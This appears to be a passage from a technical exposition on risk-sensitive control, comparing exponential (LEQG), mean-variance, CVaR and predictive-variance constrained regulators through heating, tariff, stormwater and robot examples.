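A designer who minimises the mean plus a multiple of the variance never chooses a gain in this region, because the best constant gain stays below 0.766 however large the multiple is. With θ = 0.25 and the multiple θ/4 from the expansion, the best constant gain is 0.68, so the exponential criterion also gives a noticeably more cautious controller than its two-term approximation does.

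The room's controller has only one gain, so a constant-gain design that minimises mean and variance cannot achieve both a lower mean and a lower variance than an LEQG design with θ below 0.26. With several gains, the two designs can distribute the control effort differently, which is how Teng and colleagues could improve on both the mean and the variance of LEQG controllers.

### A plan that the operator later rejects

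Variance poses a difficulty of its own when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose next week is equally likely to be cold or mild. A cold week costs 10 and leaves nothing to decide. A mild week costs nothing, but the operator must then choose a tariff for the following week. The fixed tariff costs 3, and the variable tariff costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. The operator wants to minimise the mean cost plus 0.2 times the variance.

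| | Fixed tariff | Variable tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Judged before the first week | 6.5 + 0.2 × 12.25 = 8.95 | 6 + 0.2 × 18 = 9.6 |
| Judged after a mild week | 3 | 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8 |

Before the first week, the operator's best plan is to take the fixed tariff if that week turns out mild. After a mild week, the operator still has the same objective but now prefers the variable tariff, and abandons the plan. An objective that allows such reversals is called time-inconsistent.

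The reversal occurs because the total variance is the average of the variances within each kind of week plus the variance between their means. The plan made in advance tries to reduce the second part by moving the cost of a mild week closer to 10. Once the week turns out mild, a cold one is no longer possible, so this reason disappears. Variance also penalizes costs below the mean. If the planner's only choice were whether to throw away 2 euros after a mild week, it would do so, because this lowers the objective from 10 to 9.2.

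With the exponential criterion, the expectation splits into branches:

E exp(θC/2) = ½ exp(5θ) + ½ E[exp(θC/2) given a mild week].

Lowering the second term lowers the total, so the operator makes the same choice for a mild week whether deciding before or after the week. At θ = 0.8, which gives the same multiple of 0.2 in the expansion, the variable tariff is worth 2.73 after a mild week. It also has the lower J in advance, 8.40 compared with 8.41. By the delta property, costs the operator has already paid do not affect the choice either. This consistency depends on not discounting inside the exponential, as Jaquette's example showed.

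For this reason, dynamic programming with the original state variables works for the exponential criterion but generally fails for mean plus variance. A designer can still compute the best plan in advance and commit to it, but this takes more computation, and the plan may later require actions that are no longer optimal for the same objective evaluated from that time onward.

### The worst few per cent

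Variance is not the only alternative. The conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For heating controller B, with its cost of 55 on one day in ten and 5 otherwise, CVaR is 55 at α = 0.1 and 30 at α = 0.2. For computation one can use

CVaR = min over s of [s + E max(C − s, 0)/α].

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat the exponential criterion and CVaR as two cases of one formula, the minimum over s of s + E ℓ(C − s). Here ℓ(t) is max(t, 0)/α for CVaR and (exp(θt/2) − 1)/(θ/2) for the exponential criterion.

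CVaR, too, is time-inconsistent. To use dynamic programming, the controller has to track an additional state variable, which starts at s and falls by the cost of each step. Smith and Chapman (2021) measured how much computing time this adds in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*. They tested a thermostat meant to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C for an hour, and a pair of stormwater tanks with a pump between them. The additional variable multiplied the grid size by 67 for the thermostat and by 491 for the tanks.

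| System | Computing time, exponential | Computing time, CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Stormwater tanks | 10 minutes | 136 hours |

They then simulated 10 million runs for each setting. (They use Whittle's sign for θ, reversed here.) When the room started at 19.8 or 20 degrees, increasing θ up to 60 reduced the variance and raised the mean. When it started at 20.5 or 21 degrees, this held only up to about θ = 2.5, and the gain was trivial. Beyond that, the mean and the variance both rose. In the stormwater system, with starting water levels of 2 and 5 feet, both rose as θ increased. The useful range of θ depends on the system and its starting point, so the designer cannot know in advance where it ends.

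Smith and Chapman found a steady trade-off in a linear-quadratic version of the thermostat, over the whole range they tested. The heating problem shows that linearity alone does not guarantee this. Smith and Chapman's room starts about 12 degrees from its target, so most of the variance comes from that large error combined with the noise, and stronger control reduces it. The figures for the heating problem, by contrast, are for a room already near its target.

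Smith and Chapman recommend CVaR when the system is small enough and the requirements concern quantiles, as in rules for storms that occur once in a hundred years. They see a better case for the exponential in indoor comfort, though after working on their own thermostat example, they doubted that θ controls the variance well enough in practice.

The comparison also depends on the length of the task. Over 1,000 hours, the total cost of the heating problem is close to Gaussian, and its CVaR at 5 per cent is about the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. By this measure the LQG gain is better than the gain of 0.758 (1,791 against 1,836), but by J at θ = 0.25 it is worse (2,620 against 2,320). The mean grows in proportion to time but the standard deviation only with its square root, so as runs get longer, someone who cares about the worst 5 per cent of them has less reason to accept a higher mean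 cost. In J with a fixed θ, this trade-off does not change with the length of the run.

### Limiting the surprise in each step

In *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2020), Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues found a measure of variability that adds up over time. At each step, they take the difference between the state cost and the value predicted one step earlier, square it and average it. The sum over all steps is the predictive variance. Their controller minimises the usual LQG cost while keeping the predictive variance below a limit the designer sets.

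In the heating problem, let x̂ be the predicted temperature error, so that the actual one is x̂ + w. The surprise in the state cost is

(x̂ + w)² − (x̂² + 1) = 2x̂w + w² − 1,

and for Gaussian noise its mean square is 4x̂² + 2. The constraint is therefore quadratic in the state. A Lagrange multiplier μ adds it to the cost, and the weight on x² rises from 1 to 1 + 4μ. With several state variables the state weight Q becomes Q + 4μQWQ, which is larger in directions that are both costly and noisy. What remains is an ordinary LQG problem. As μ rises, the mean cost never falls and the predictive variance never rises, so a simple bisection finds the μ that just meets the limit.

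| μ | Gain | Mean per hour | Predictive variance per hour | Variance of total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 2.68 | 7.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.732 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 6.32 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 1.77 | 2.09 | 6.52 |
| infinity (limit) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

There is no breakdown point, and under the standard LQG conditions the long-run controller is stable for every μ. But the last two columns diverge because the predictive variance leaves out the control effort and ignores how errors persist from one step to the next. Continuing to tighten the constraint therefore eventually makes the total cost more variable. The stability guarantee also assumes that the model is correct. With noisy measurements, a heavier state weight can make a controller more fragile, as Doyle showed with an example plant in 1978.

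The method's main advantage is that the noise need not be Gaussian, as long as it has a finite fourth moment. Suppose a robot on a line has no control cost, and a gust pushes it by 10 with probability 0.1 at each step. The LQG controller cancels the average push, so the robot ends each step at −1 or, after a gust, at 9. Its state cost is 1 or 81. With μ = 0.5, the controller pushes harder against the wind. The positions become −3 and 7 and the costs 9 and 49, so the mean cost rises from 9 to 13 and the variance falls from 576 to 144. As μ grows, the positions tend to −5 and 5, and both costs tend to 25.

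The LEQG formulas cannot produce this lean because they assume Gaussian noise and use only its covariance. The exponential criterion itself can produce it, since minimising the expected exponential numerically for the actual gusts gives a calm position of −3.45 at θ = 0.1. The general complaint of Tsiamis and colleagues is still fair, because other skewed distributions rarely allow a closed-form solution and heavy tails can make the expectation infinite.

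They also simulated a flying robot with strong, gusty wind along one axis and weak wind along the other. The cost function weighted position errors twice as heavily along the calm axis, so the LQG controller reacted more strongly there, with a position gain of 0.925 compared with 0.697 on the windy axis. The risk-constrained controller instead reacted more strongly on the windy axis, with a gain of 2.10 compared with 1.12 on the calm axis. It made large state costs much rarer than LQG or LEQG control did, but it used more control effort and performed slightly worse in light wind. The LEQG controller, which broke down at about θ = 0.0013, still had large errors in gusts. It was a weak baseline, as Tsiamis and colleagues more or less acknowledge, because they had to give it a Gaussian model of non-Gaussian wind.

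### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Several later designs build on the predictive variance. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LQR with Temporally Coupled States*, add a penalty on sudden changes, which would suit a building whose occupants dislike jumps in temperature. If the hourly cost of the heating problem includes x_t² + (x_t − x_{t−1})², the mean square of the surprise becomes

4(2x̂_t − x_{t−1})² + 8.

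With the coupling, the risk term alone is smallest when the controller removes half of an error per hour, whereas without it the controller would have to remove all of the error. Wei and colleagues include the last few states in a larger state, and the solution is again a Riccati recursion. In 5,000 simulations of a mass that received occasional jolts, a larger risk weight gave steadier paths but required more effort. With other settings, a larger weight did not consistently narrow the spread of the position, which the criterion does not penalise separately.

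*Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025) treats the long-run version as a learning problem. One part of the algorithm estimates the current controller's cost while another improves the controller, and the method converges faster than standard policy gradients. *Ergodic-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) limits the variability of the accumulated cost over an infinite horizon. There, a limit on CVaR essentially reduces to a limit on an asymptotic variance, which avoids the large grids that slowed down Smith and Chapman's method.

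### What the exponential form offers in return

The predictive variance weakens one traditional argument for the exponential, that it alone combines risk aversion with a simple recursion. The argument still holds when the alternative is the variance of the total cost or CVaR. When the aim is to limit risk in the total cost, the exponential needs no additional state variable if the state is known, and the LEQG problem has an exact solution even with noisy measurements.

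Robustness is the stronger reply. Tsiamis and colleagues regard risk and robustness as separate matters, because gusts can do harm even when the model describes them perfectly. That is true, but variance and robustness are still connected. Suppose that the true model lies within a relative entropy d of the nominal one. Inserting the mean m and variance v into the minimax formula, with J ≈ m + (θ/4)v, gives a worst mean cost of about

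m + √(2dv).

A low variance therefore protects against small model errors. For the LQG heating controller with d = 0.01 per hour, the approximation gives a worst case of 1.99, close to the exact 2.03. With d = 0.5, it gives 4.27, but the exact worst case is 6.61. The difference comes from the higher cumulants, which also make the variance rise when θ is large. A designer who controls only the variance will underestimate how high the cost can be when the model is badly wrong.
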